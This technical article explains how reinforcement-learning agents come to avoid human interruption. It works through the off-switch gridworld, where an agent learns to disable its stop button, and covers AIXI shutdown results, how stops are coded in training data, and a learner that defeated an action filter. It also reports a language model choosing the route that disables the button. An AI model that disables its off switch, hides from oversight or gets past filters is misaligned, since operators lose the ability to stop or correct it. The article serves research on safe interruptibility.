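# Learned interruption avoidance in reinforcement learners

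## Interruption, reward and three kinds of persistence

Learned interruption avoidance is behaviour that makes people less likely to stop a reinforcement-learning agent or take over its actions, and that the agent learned because it earned more reward in training. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. An agent that has learned to avoid interruption might take a longer route around a place where operators often halt it, or disable the mechanism they use to halt it. It can do either without having any concept of an operator or a switch.

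In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a human operator who occasionally has to press a big red button to stop a robot from continuing a harmful sequence of actions. If the robot expects reward from that sequence, it may learn in the long run to avoid the interruption, for example by disabling the button. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the right reward for the task, so the bias toward avoiding interruption comes from the interventions, which the learner treats as part of the task.

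### A corridor of five cells

Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains much of the basic vocabulary with a vertical corridor of five cells. The top and bottom cells are exits, and the three between them are labelled A, B and C here, from top to bottom. The agent's *state* is the cell it occupies, and its two *actions* are up and down. It gets a *reward* of 1 for entering the lower exit and 0 for every other move. A run from the start to an exit is an *episode*. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and the best policy is to go down in every state.

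The *return* adds up the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks from A straight to the lower exit collects its reward on the third move and has a return of 0.9², or 0.81. The *value of an action*, which the literature writes as Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Under the best policy the corridor has these values:

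| Cell | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.81 | 1 |

An agent that has this table needs no plan. It looks up its cell and takes the action with the larger number.

The values depend heavily on γ. When γ is 0, every entry becomes 0 except the 1 for going down from C, because only the reward from the next move counts. When γ is 1, every move is worth 1 except the step from A into the upper exit, so the agent has no reason to hurry. Murphy gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Two extra steps therefore reduce the return by about 2 per cent, which is a small loss for a detour that removes a real danger of losing all of it.

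*Reinforcement Learning* also gives a second interpretation of the discount factor, in which 1 − γ is the probability that the interaction will end at the next step. On this reading, every discounted learner already allows for a fixed chance of a sudden stop. The learner's actions can't change that chance, so it gives the learner no reason to prefer a safer route. Interruption affects behaviour when some actions make a stop more likely than others.

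### How learners find the numbers

The agent does not begin with the table. It has to estimate the values from experience, and two of the best-known methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, do so by correcting one entry after every move. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then makes this change:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · (the largest Q-value in s′)]

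Sarsa uses nearly the same formula:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · (the Q-value in s′ of the action the agent takes next)]

The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards the new evidence. Both methods usually add some exploration, so the agent takes a random action with a small probability and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Without exploration, it would never try most of its available actions.

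A single random move in the corridor shows the difference between the two formulas. An agent that already has the values in the table steps down from B to C, where the random choice sends it back up. Q-learning multiplies the best entry for C, which is 1, by 0.9 and gets 0.9, so the value of stepping down from B doesn't change. Sarsa uses the entry for the move the agent made, which is 0.81, and gets 0.73. With a learning rate of 0.1, the random move at C therefore lowers the value of the step before it from 0.90 to about 0.88.

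Over many episodes, Sarsa estimates the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including its random slips, while Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy available to it. Researchers call Sarsa an *on-policy* method and Q-learning an *off-policy* one. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) distinguishes the two by the source of the experience. Sarsa improves its estimates with transitions that its own policy generated, while Q-learning can use transitions from another policy. This distinction matters so much for interruption because an operator who forces the agent back up from C produces the same sequence of moves as the random slip did.

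*Policy-gradient* methods instead adjust the parameters of the policy itself, often the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the expected return. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, runs an episode and makes the actions taken more probable in proportion to the total return. Its estimates are noisy, so many variants also learn the expected return from each state and use it as a baseline. Actions become more probable if they did better than the baseline and less probable if they did worse. A2C, which later experiments use, is one such variant. These methods spread credit widely. If the agent stepped on a button and later reached its goal, the good return strengthens that step along with the rest of the route, without the method separately estimating the button's effect.

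REINFORCE and A2C are on-policy, but not every method that learns a policy directly is. Murphy classifies soft actor-critic, for example, as off-policy. Whether a method stores values or a policy therefore doesn't determine whose actions it learns from.

All the methods so far are *model-free*. They store what has led to reward, without a model for predicting consequences. A *model-based* method first learns how the world responds to actions and where the rewards are, then computes a policy from that model, for instance by searching ahead through possible sequences of moves. In the corridor, a Q-learner that starts with a table of zeros learns nothing until it first reaches the lower exit, and then only the entry for going down from C rises. The next time it passes from B to C, the entry for B rises, and after that the one for A. A model-based agent that has learned what "down" does and what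 reward the lower exit gives can work out the value of going down from A without ever having walked the whole way.

The term "model-free" describes the learning algorithm. A large network trained by such an algorithm may or may not have learned to compute something like predictions internally, and the only way to find out is to study the network.

### What counts as an interruption

An interruption is an outside intervention that stops an agent or replaces its actions for a time. The term covers at least three arrangements, each with a different effect on what the agent learns.

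The operator may *end the episode*, in which case the agent receives no further reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) points out that this can lead an agent either to avoid shutdown or to seek it. If shutdown means a return of 0 from then on, an agent that expects a positive return from continuing does better by preventing shutdown, and an agent that expects a negative return does better by causing it. The agent is indifferent only if it expects a return of exactly zero.

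The operator may instead *freeze* the agent, so that the episode continues while the agent stays where it is. Leike and colleagues used freezing in their off-switch gridworld, a small test environment in which the agent can disable its own interruption mechanism by taking a detour. The agent loses one point at every step in this environment, even while frozen, so freezing lowers its total reward more than ending the episode immediately would.

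In an *action override*, the form of interruption that Orseau and Armstrong work with, the agent keeps running but temporarily follows a different policy supplied by its designers. That policy might make a robot step back from a cliff or stop all movement. A person's press of the button is an event in the world, but it takes effect inside the agent, by changing which policy selects the actions. Orseau and Armstrong chose this design so that interruptions would not appear to the learner as part of the task.

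Suppose an operator in the corridor intervenes on half of the agent's arrivals in C. Without interruptions, stepping down from B is worth 0.9. If the operator ends the episode or freezes the agent in C, the average falls to 0.45, because half of the attempts earn no reward. If the operator only forces the agent one step back up, the average is about 0.76, because the agent returns and tries again.

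The forms of interruption also differ in the experience they leave behind, and this matters more than the size of the loss. If someone shuts down or freezes an agent in C, its record shows that it moved into C and no reward followed. The agent can't tell from this record whether an operator or a trapdoor stopped it. A method that learns from outcomes will therefore treat C as a bad place to go, which is correct by the method's own standard. After an override, the record instead contains a move that the agent's policy did not choose, and the algorithm's designer can decide how that move should affect learning. Research on *safe interruptibility*, the property that interruptions leave no lasting bias in what the agent learns, starts from this choice.

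The same press of a stop button on a real machine could enter the training data as the end of an episode, as a long period of standing still, or as a series of "stay" actions that another policy selected. Engineers choose among these when they decide how to log the event, perhaps without thinking of the choice as a safety decision.

### Three kinds of persistence

Learned avoidance is easy to confuse with two other ways a machine can continue against its operators' wishes.

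*Mechanical persistence* means continuing against an operator's correction because a fixed rule requires it, with no learning involved. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes MCAS, a function on the original Boeing 737 MAX that trimmed the nose down when a sensor indicated a high angle to the airflow. If pilots countered it with their trim switches while the high reading persisted, it trimmed the nose down again after five seconds. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other, automatic nose-down inputs came more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered each of them, the last few only in part. The rule did not change in response to the pilots' corrections or to anything that happened on earlier flights.

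*Learned interruption avoidance* does depend on what happened before. Suppose a model-free learner is trained in a building where operators often halt it in a certain passage, and a button off to one side disables the halting mechanism. Early in training, the learner sometimes presses the button by chance while exploring, and those episodes reach the goal more often than the rest. The value of the step towards the button rises, then the value of the step before it, until the learner makes the detour every time. It does this because past detours led to more reward. Its table has an entry for turning left at the corner but none for the operator or for being off. If the operators stopped interrupting, the learner would keep making the detour until further training lowered the old values, or indefinitely if training had already finished. In that sense the detour is a *habit*, a stored response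 that continues for a time after the reason for it has gone.

*Planned resistance* can occur even if the agent has never been interrupted or locked a door before. The agent has a model of its surroundings that includes the operator. It predicts that if the operator reaches the switch, it will stop and lose the reward still to come. It searches its options, finds that locking the door gives a higher predicted return, and locks it. Orseau and Armstrong cite Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom for the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown would lower its expected reward. The ability to plan does not make resistance inevitable, though. They prove that even an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible, so that it does not try to prevent repeated overrides.

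The learner at the button and the planner at the door have the same *incentive*, if the word means a feature of an objective that makes a change of behaviour increase reward. Only the planner represents that increase. This difference determines what an operator should try after a correction fails. Engineers can stop mechanical persistence by rewriting the rule. They can train a habit away by removing the reward that sustains it, and if they install a second switch of a new type, a simple learner has no stored response to it. A planner can look for another way to stay on if its button is removed.

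In the middle case, optimization produced the habit, as it produces the planner's choice of the locked door, but the agent may carry it out without predicting the result, as MCAS did when it repeated its trim. The lack of prediction is reassuring as long as the habit covers one button in one building. If training ran longer, over more varied tasks, with many kinds of interruption and many ways around them, the learned responses might cover so many of the means of stopping the agent that an operator would gain little from knowing they were habits rather than plans.

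## How reward teaches an agent to avoid interruption

The off-switch gridworld is small enough to show how an agent learns to avoid interruption, one entry of the value table at a time. Leike and colleagues describe it as a warehouse. The agent has to walk from its starting tile to a goal, and the shortest route goes through a narrow corridor where someone often has to turn the agent off so that it doesn't collide with human workers. One tile in the corridor represents this interruption. Each time the agent enters the tile, it has a 50 per cent chance of being held there until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption mechanism by stepping on a button elsewhere in the warehouse.

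The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and loses 1 point at every step. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) counts 8 steps for the direct route and 12 for the route over the button, so the returns are 42 and 38 if nothing stops the agent. A frozen agent keeps losing points until the step limit, so its return is about −100.

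### The price of the button

On the direct route, the agent gets 42 points half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −29. The button route always gives 38. Pressing the button therefore gains the agent an average of 67 points per episode, although the press itself has no reward attached.

The agent would press the button even if interruptions were rare. If the chance of interruption is p, the direct route returns 42 − 142p on average, which falls below the detour's 38 once p exceeds 4/142, or about 2.8 per cent. The detour therefore has the higher average return if an operator stops the agent on one trip in 30, but not if the operator stops it on one trip in 40.

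Leike and colleagues also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers want. It equals the reward on episodes without an interruption, so the direct route scores 42 and the longer route 38. The designers want the agent to take the direct route and accept the interruptions, but the agent earns more reward by taking four extra steps to avoid them.

A planner can do this arithmetic without any training in the warehouse. Gallego gave language models the layout and rules of the grid and asked for a complete sequence of moves, without mentioning safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step route over the button under a fixed prompt, with no earlier episodes to learn from. Presumably it worked out the route from the description, or the puzzle was in its training data. Gemini 3 Flash showed no such clear pattern. An observer who sees only the detour can't tell whether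 it came from planning or habit, so it helps to trace how a learner with no description of the button arrives at the same route.

### From the frozen tile back to the fork

This example uses a slightly simplified layout with the same route lengths. The two routes split at the start. On the direct route, the agent enters the interruption tile on its fourth move and needs four more to reach the goal. The button is two moves to the side of the start, so the detour to it adds four steps. The learner is a Q-learner whose table starts at zero, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99. Leike and colleagues gave their agents the same discount, although the environment itself doesn't discount. This example treats the freeze as an event in the environment, and the agent can observe whether it is frozen and whether the interruption mechanism is off.

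The drop in value starts at the frozen tile. All four moves have the same effect there, so one entry is enough. On the first frozen step the agent receives −1 and stays where it is, and the entry drops from 0 to −0.1. On the next step it drops to about −0.2, because the update now adds the entry's own negative value to the new loss. A freeze of 96 steps brings it to about −9, and ten such freezes to about −62. It settles at −100, where 0.99 times the value, minus 1, equals the value itself. This assumes that the learner does not treat the 100-step limit as a real ending, a choice that matters a good deal below. Without a discount the entry would keep falling with every freeze.

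The value of moving onto the tile changes next. Half the time the move leads to the frozen state, worth −100, and half the time to a free tile four moves from the goal, worth 44.6. The new value is therefore −1 + 0.99 × (44.6 − 100)/2, or −28.4. Later updates carry this back one cell at a time, to −29.2, then −29.9, and finally −30.6 for the first step along the direct route, so going straight on at the fork now looks bad. Each update used only a reward of −1 and the value of the neighbouring cell.

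At some point the agent steps onto the button by chance, passes through the corridor without freezing and reaches the goal. The estimated value of the last move on that trip rises from 0 to 4.9, and further trips bring it towards 49. Later trips also raise the values of the earlier moves, working back from the goal one cell at a time, as in the five-cell corridor. After enough trips, the step onto the button is worth 34.8, and the first step towards it from the fork is worth 33.4.

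With one-step updates, the agent needs at least 12 successful trips before the gain affects its value estimate at the fork, and many more before that estimate is accurate. Most modern learners are faster. Some replay stored transitions many times, and Leike and colleagues' A2C agent updated on stretches of five steps, which can carry the reward back five moves at once.

The losses also help the agent find the button. As the direct route's value falls towards −30, moves the agent has hardly tried still have values near zero. An agent that picks the move with the highest value will therefore start trying them, and one of them leads towards the button. This depends on every value in the table starting at zero. A neural network's early estimates are less even, and updating one can shift the others.

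The one-step learner also needs to observe whether the mechanism is off. If it can't, it learns one set of corridor values for both cases, and going to the button only brings it back to cells it could have entered four steps earlier. The button would then look like a waste of time, however often it had helped. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call this confusion *state-aliasing* and study it in agents that can't observe how much time remains. REINFORCE would still give the button credit, because it uses the return of the whole episode.

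### How far the agent must explore and look ahead

An agent that never presses the button can't learn the habit of pressing it. While all its moves are random, the chance of walking straight from the start to the button is one in 16. When only 1 per cent of moves are random and the highest entries favour other moves, the chance falls to one in 160,000. Leike and colleagues trained their agents for a million steps. For one of the two agents, Rainbow, they lowered the share of random moves from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over the first 900,000 steps. They call random moves an inefficient way to explore a gridworld, and their agents needed a good deal of tuning to collect the visible reward well. A trained agent that ignores an off switch may have stopped exploring too early, so its behaviour is weak evidence that the learning method is safe.

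The discount factor has to be high enough for a reward 12 steps away to matter. There is a neat condition for this if the learner treats a freeze as lasting for good. The agent pays the step cost on either route until it reaches the goal, so the routes differ only in how likely and how soon that is. A detour of d extra steps multiplies the benefit of arriving by γ^d. The risk on the direct route multiplies it by 1 − p. The button wins when

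γ^d > 1 − p

With four extra steps and a 50 per cent risk of interruption, γ has to exceed about 0.84. An agent with γ = 0.9 learns to press the button, and one with γ = 0.8 learns to walk straight into the corridor. At γ = 0.99, even a detour of 68 extra steps would be worth taking. Raising the goal's reward from 50 to 500 would not change the route, because the condition does not depend on that reward. For a given detour, the choice depends on how much the agent discounts later reward and how often people stop it.

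### When ending the episode is a loss and when it is a relief

So far, the interruption has frozen the agent, and the agent has lost a point for each step. Changing either rule can change what the agent learns. The table gives undiscounted returns in the simplified layout.

| Course of the episode | −1 per step | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route without interruption | 42 | 58 |
| Route over the button | 38 | 62 |
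| Operator ends the episode at the tile | −4 | 4 |
| Tile freezes the agent | −100 | 100 |
| Agent wanders and enters the goal on step 100 | −50 | 150 |

An agent that earns a point per step scores higher if it is frozen than if it reaches the goal promptly, and it scores highest by wandering until the last moment and then entering the goal. It therefore has a strong reason to avoid anything that ends the episode, including completing its task.

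A step penalty alone does not make an agent prefer being stopped. In the original warehouse, the agent still loses by being stopped early, because it misses the 50 points ahead. If the goal were worth only 3 points, an agent on the tile would get −1 by walking on and 0 by stopping, so it would learn to prefer the stop.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is an idealised agent, impossible to compute in practice, that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The probabilities in its hypotheses may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent receives no further observation, which they call its death. They show that, for an agent that maximises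 value, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever.

Suppose an agent knows its true environment and always has some action whose value isn't zero. If rewards are never negative, the agent will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that the range is −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, turns death from the worst outcome into the best. In an interaction that never ends, the same shift would lower every policy's value equally and leave their ranking unchanged.

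*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example in which subtracting a constant from the rewards changes whether an agent avoids death. A safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves with each later step. Always playing safe is then worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent takes the risk.

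Wyeth and Hutter doubt part of the earlier interpretation because they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It may only reflect hypotheses that stop producing predictions. This weakens claims about what AIXI believes about its own survival. The effect of the reward's sign still holds, because it depends only on counting everything after the stop as zero.

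The comparison between AIXI and the table learner is also limited because AIXI cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, along the path it actually takes, goes to zero as it survives, even in a dangerous environment. Only death would correct the estimate. A learner trained in episodes keeps its table when an episode ends, so it starts the next episode with what it learned from the last interruption. Trial and error can therefore teach an agent to avoid only interruptions after which training continues, not a permanent shutdown after which nobody updates or copies the agent.

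Engineers have encountered the same effect by accident in *adversarial imitation learning*, where a classifier called the discriminator judges whether each move looks like an expert's, and the learner's reward depends on that judgement. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that one common reward formula can give only positive numbers and another only negative ones, while both implicitly assign zero to everything after an episode ends. The positive formula therefore rewards the agent for staying in the episode, whatever the discriminator's judgement. To show this, they replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that gave every move the same score. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's reward without seeing any demonstrations. Because its reward was constant,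 it could learn only to make the episode last.

The same formula failed completely on a simulated robot arm that had to finish its task quickly, even with 600 demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that an agent can collect more of such a reward by moving in loops or hovering near states the expert visited. A third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but they tend to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, and agents then learn to end their episodes early. A fall or a finished task is not a human intervention, so these experiments support the mechanism but give little evidence of how often it leads agents to avoid human intervention. They do show that a reward formula chosen for other reasons can make an agent prefer to stay in the episode.

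They add an explicit state for "after the end" and let the discriminator learn a reward for it from the demonstrations, instead of treating the value of an ending as zero. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes a drawback of this method, that engineers must wrap each environment to add the extra states and treat a finite task as an infinite one.

### An ending or a cut-off

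In many cases engineers can avoid assigning zero by recording correctly why the episode stopped. Pardo and colleagues separate two cases. A robot that falls has reached a *terminal state*, and no further reward was available to it. A robot that runs into a time limit has only been cut off, and it would have earned more if the run had continued. A method that updates one estimate from another should treat the last transition accordingly:

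- if the environment itself ended the episode, the target for the update is r;
- if anything else did, the target is r + γ · (the estimated value of the state the agent had reached).

Using the second target is called *bootstrapping* from the last state. Pardo and colleagues show the difference on a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner, where every episode stops after three steps. A Q-learner that treats the time limit as an ending always heads for the nearer goal. One that bootstraps learns to head for the more valuable goal, even when it starts too far away to get there in three steps. In a larger test, a Hopper agent that bootstrapped learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps after training in episodes of 200.

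They add that the method is valid for any early stop that the environment did not cause. They have time limits and training schedules in mind, but an operator's decision to end an episode also fits the description. The next table applies both codings to the warehouse and gives the discounted value of the first step on each route, with a 50 per cent chance of interruption.

| What happens at the tile, and how the learner codes it | Direct route | Button route |
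|---|---|---|
| Freeze; step limit coded as a cut-off | −30.6 | 33.4 |
| Freeze; step limit coded as an ending | about −6 | 33.4 |
| Operator ends the episode; coded as an ending | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| Operator ends the episode; coded as a cut-off | 38.9 | 33.4 |

In the last two rows the agent has the same experiences. It walks to the tile, and half the time the operator stops it there. The rows differ only in a flag in the training data, which marks the stop as either an ending or a cut-off. If the flag marks an ending, half of the agent's arrivals appear to earn no further reward, and it learns to press the button. If the flag marks a cut-off, the learner counts the reward the agent would probably have earned from the tile onwards. Interruptions then don't lower the value of the direct route.

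The first two rows show that the flag doesn't help if the record includes the freeze. The learner still trains on 96 real steps at −1 each, and treating the step limit correctly increases the estimated loss, because the agent then expects the losses to continue past the limit. To keep the agent from learning to avoid interruption, an engineer would have to cut the episode at the freeze and discard the idle steps.

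Bootstrapping also needs a sound estimate of the value beyond the interruption. In the warehouse, the agent can learn this estimate because it passes the tile freely half the time. If the operator stopped it on every trip, it could not learn the value of the far side from any episode on the direct route, and the credit would be based on a guess. Pardo and colleagues note that, in general, the method depends on reliable predictions and thus on enough exploration. Plain REINFORCE has no such estimate, so an early stop before a large reward counts as a poor result regardless of how the stop is flagged.

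Older software made it easy to miscode a time limit as a true ending. OpenAI's Gym, for years the usual interface between learners and simulated environments, returned the same "done" signal for every kind of stop, so code that relied on that signal alone treated every stop as an ending. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of how environment design affects simulated walking, reports that bootstrapping at time limits clearly improved results on some robots. It also notes that researchers often overlooked this choice or left it undocumented.

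Current libraries separate the two. Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, returns separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals, and Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* tells users to remove the future value only when "terminated" is true. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same treatment as standard practice for off-policy methods. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, which covers the older interface, explains one exception. A deadline that is part of the task counts as a termination, and the agent should then be able to observe the time remaining.

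An engineer who adds a stop button has to decide how to code a person pressing it. According to the Farama Foundation's source code for Gymnasium's time-limit wrapper, the wrapper is the only component that issues the truncation signal unless the environment defines one itself, so the engineer has to set the flag by hand. If the engineer groups the stop with crashes and falls because the robot has stopped working in each case, the agent will learn to treat the operator as a hazard.

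## Avoiding the cause, the occasion or the means of interruption

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions in several ways. Suppose an operator often stops a delivery robot for speeding across a busy warehouse aisle. The robot may learn to slow down there, which removes the *cause* of the interruption and is the response the operator would welcome. It may learn to take another route, which avoids the *occasion*, the situation in which operators tend to step in. Or it may learn to remove the *means* by disabling the stop signal, as the gridworld agent does with its button. A training signal based only on the number of interruptions rewards all three, because each reduces that number.

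### A robot that stays indoors

Orseau and Armstrong give an example of avoiding the occasion. A warehouse robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1, which is higher because carrying is more important to its designers. It rains half the time. When the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, and it earns nothing for the trip.

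The simplest comparison treats each trip as a single decision and ignores the time it takes to go out. Without interventions, a trip earns 1 and sorting earns 0.6, so the robot should go out. When people stop half the trips, the average trip earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or 0.5, so the robot does better by sorting. Sorting earns more on average whenever people stop more than 40 per cent of trips.

The comparison depends on how one counts time, because the original diagram shows going outside as a separate move with a reward of 0. If the robot returns inside with every box, it needs two moves to earn 1 point, or 0.5 per move, and sorting is the better choice even in dry weather. The example works as intended if the robot can go from one box to the next without repeating the move outside. It then earns close to 1 per move over a long run without interventions. With a 50 per cent chance of shutdown at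 each box, it carries an average of one box every three moves and earns about 0.33 per move.

People cut the robot's trips short because of rain, not because of anything it did wrong, but the interventions still lowered the average return from carrying boxes. A robot that could observe the weather before leaving might learn to carry boxes on dry days and sort on wet ones. Without that information, it stops carrying boxes altogether, even though that is the more valuable work.

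An engineer could delete the interrupted trips from the training data. In this example that would restore the right comparison, because the rain doesn't depend on what the robot does. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. If people mostly stopped trips on which the robot had overloaded itself, the remaining data would include only the overloaded trips that ended well, and overloading would look harmless.

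### Interventions as a training signal

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already right, in which case an interruption gives the agent no information about its task. Engineers who build robots and cars, by contrast, often have no good formula for the reward, and they treat a person's decision to step in as evidence of a mistake.

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car in this way on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The car used a single camera image and its current speed and steering to set its steering angle and target speed. Its reward was its forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over. The value of a state therefore reflected how far the car would travel before an intervention. Because a takeover cut off further reward, the researchers needed no separate penalty.

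The best version compressed the camera images before learning from them, and drove the whole route without an intervention after 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes. A version that learned directly from the pixels took 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and needed one intervention in its test. Driving straight ahead the whole time needed 11 interventions.

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) dropped the task reward. Their learner gets −1 for the move just before an intervention and 0 for every other move. They argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who brakes hard before a collision gives a poor demonstration of driving, but the car can still learn to avoid the situation that made braking necessary. Under a person's supervision, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded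 in every test after 20 minutes, including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a piece of cloth, with a success rate of 95 per cent.

This works only if the timing of interventions carries information about bad actions. Luo and colleagues tested that with simulated operators. In one test, a two-legged walker learned from an operator that scored only about 20 at controlling the walker, on a scale where a good policy scores 100. The learner scored 103 when the operator stepped in mainly after actions that a separate value estimate rated clearly worse than the operator's own, and 19 when the operator stepped in at random. In the warehouse, the rain makes the interventions nearly as uninformative as random ones.

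Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The proof assumes that, in every state, the operator will probably intervene if the agent's action is worse than the operator's by more than a set margin, and probably won't otherwise. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to an agent that can avoid the occasion for interruption by going where the operator can't see it, or remove the means by disabling the operator's controls.

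Kendall and colleagues note that an agent with their reward may avoid the occasion of interruption by not attempting difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK, which cross oncoming traffic. Their test could not show whether the car would do this because it had only one road to follow.

### When operators step in for the wrong reasons

Later work on driving has had to deal with interventions that are weak evidence of how well the car was driving. For *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 segments of real driving in which a person took over from the automated system. They point out that drivers sometimes take over when the car's plan is reasonable, and sometimes too late. A model that imitates the recorded driving may therefore learn to avoid appropriate manoeuvres or to react late. About a third of the takeovers in their raw logs concerned lane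 changes, and if many of these were needless, a car trained on them could learn to stay in its lane when it should move.

The method considers alternatives to what happened in the six seconds before each takeover, including variations on the model's own plans and the driver's correction moved earlier. A second model scores the options, and an alternative replaces the recorded driving as the training target only if its score is clearly higher. In tests on reconstructed real scenes, this raised the success rate from 70.87 to 81.60 per cent, while direct imitation reached 75.30. The gain suggests that plain imitation misses some of what can be learned from takeovers.

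Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, try to discard takeovers that the driving policy has nothing to learn from. Their system checks whether, before the takeover, another road user moved in a way the policy had rarely met in training. If not, it classes the takeover as casual and leaves it out. They report that their approach keeps the policy from becoming overly conservative. However, the system would also discard a takeover prompted by the policy driving badly in a familiar situation, because no other road user would have moved unusually.

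Kendall and colleagues used a simpler remedy, letting their safety driver undo an episode that ended for a reason other than bad driving, for example because another driver wanted to use the road. This relies on the safety driver to say why they stepped in, which is practical with one car but much harder with a fleet.

In robotics, some interventions follow a training schedule. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions (2025)* recommends that operators take over completely for the first three to five episodes and later let a robot that has gone badly off course explore until time runs out. A method that penalised every intervention would penalise the robot in the early episodes whatever it did, and would leave some of its worst mistakes unpenalised.

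*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) keeps a task reward and adds a small penalty for interventions. The robot arm earns 10 points for success and loses 2 for failure. It loses at most 0.05 points for each of the last three moves before an intervention, and only the first two interventions in an episode count. The total penalty can't exceed about 0.2 points, or 2 per cent of the reward for success, so the robot would gain very little by neglecting its task to avoid the operator.

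Even this small penalty helped. On the easiest of the five tasks, the full method reached 100 per cent success in eight minutes. Without the penalty, the robot reached 92 per cent after 30 minutes and needed help throughout. Removing the part of the method that imitates the operator's corrections lowered success further, to 20 per cent. Unlike a penalty, which only signals that something went wrong, a correction shows the robot what to do instead.

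### Getting past the means

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained learners under a learned action filter in three video games. The filter held in the two simpler games, but in the third the learner came to defeat it, though much less often after the researchers corrected the filter. This matters for robotics because engineers have begun to use learned systems to supervise learning robots. *UniIntervene (2026)* reports that an automated intervention agent needed 57 per cent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL, an earlier method that relies on human takeovers, and achieved 8.6 per cent higher average success. Its successor, *UniIntervene++ (2026)*, uses an intervention agent that learns alongside the robot's policy and decides when to step in, what to do and when to return control, with human takeover as a backstop. A learned supervisor can miss some harmful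 actions, as the filter did, and a policy that tries many actions may find them by chance.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) draw a related distinction between two incentives. A learning algorithm has an *adversarial state incentive* if it favours policies that steer towards situations where interventions restrict the agent less, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch in advance. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it favours policies that counter an intervention when it would occur, for example by choosing actions that don't trigger a constraint.

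Their distinction is useful for proofs about algorithms because it depends on where the agent's influence enters the chain of events, but it doesn't separate behavior operators want from behavior they fear. The state incentive covers both the robot that stays indoors and the agent that disables its off switch, while the policy incentive covers both slowing down to avoid triggering a speed limiter and finding an action that gets past a faulty filter.

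### What decides which lesson the agent learns

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points per delivery and loses 6 if an operator stops it, which happens at most once per run. If it speeds through the aisle, operators stop it on half of its runs. If it slows down, it loses 2 points in time, and operators still stop it by mistake on one run in ten. It loses 1.5 points by taking the longer route and 1 point by disabling the stop signal. The table gives the average return in two cases. In the first, operators step in only in the aisle. In the second, they also stop the robot on half of the runs when it takes the longer route and on nine in ten runs when it tampers with the signal.

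| What the robot does | Operators step in only in the aisle | Operators also act against detours and tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds through the aisle | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Slows down in the aisle | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Takes the longer route | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Disables the signal and speeds | 9.0 | 3.6 |

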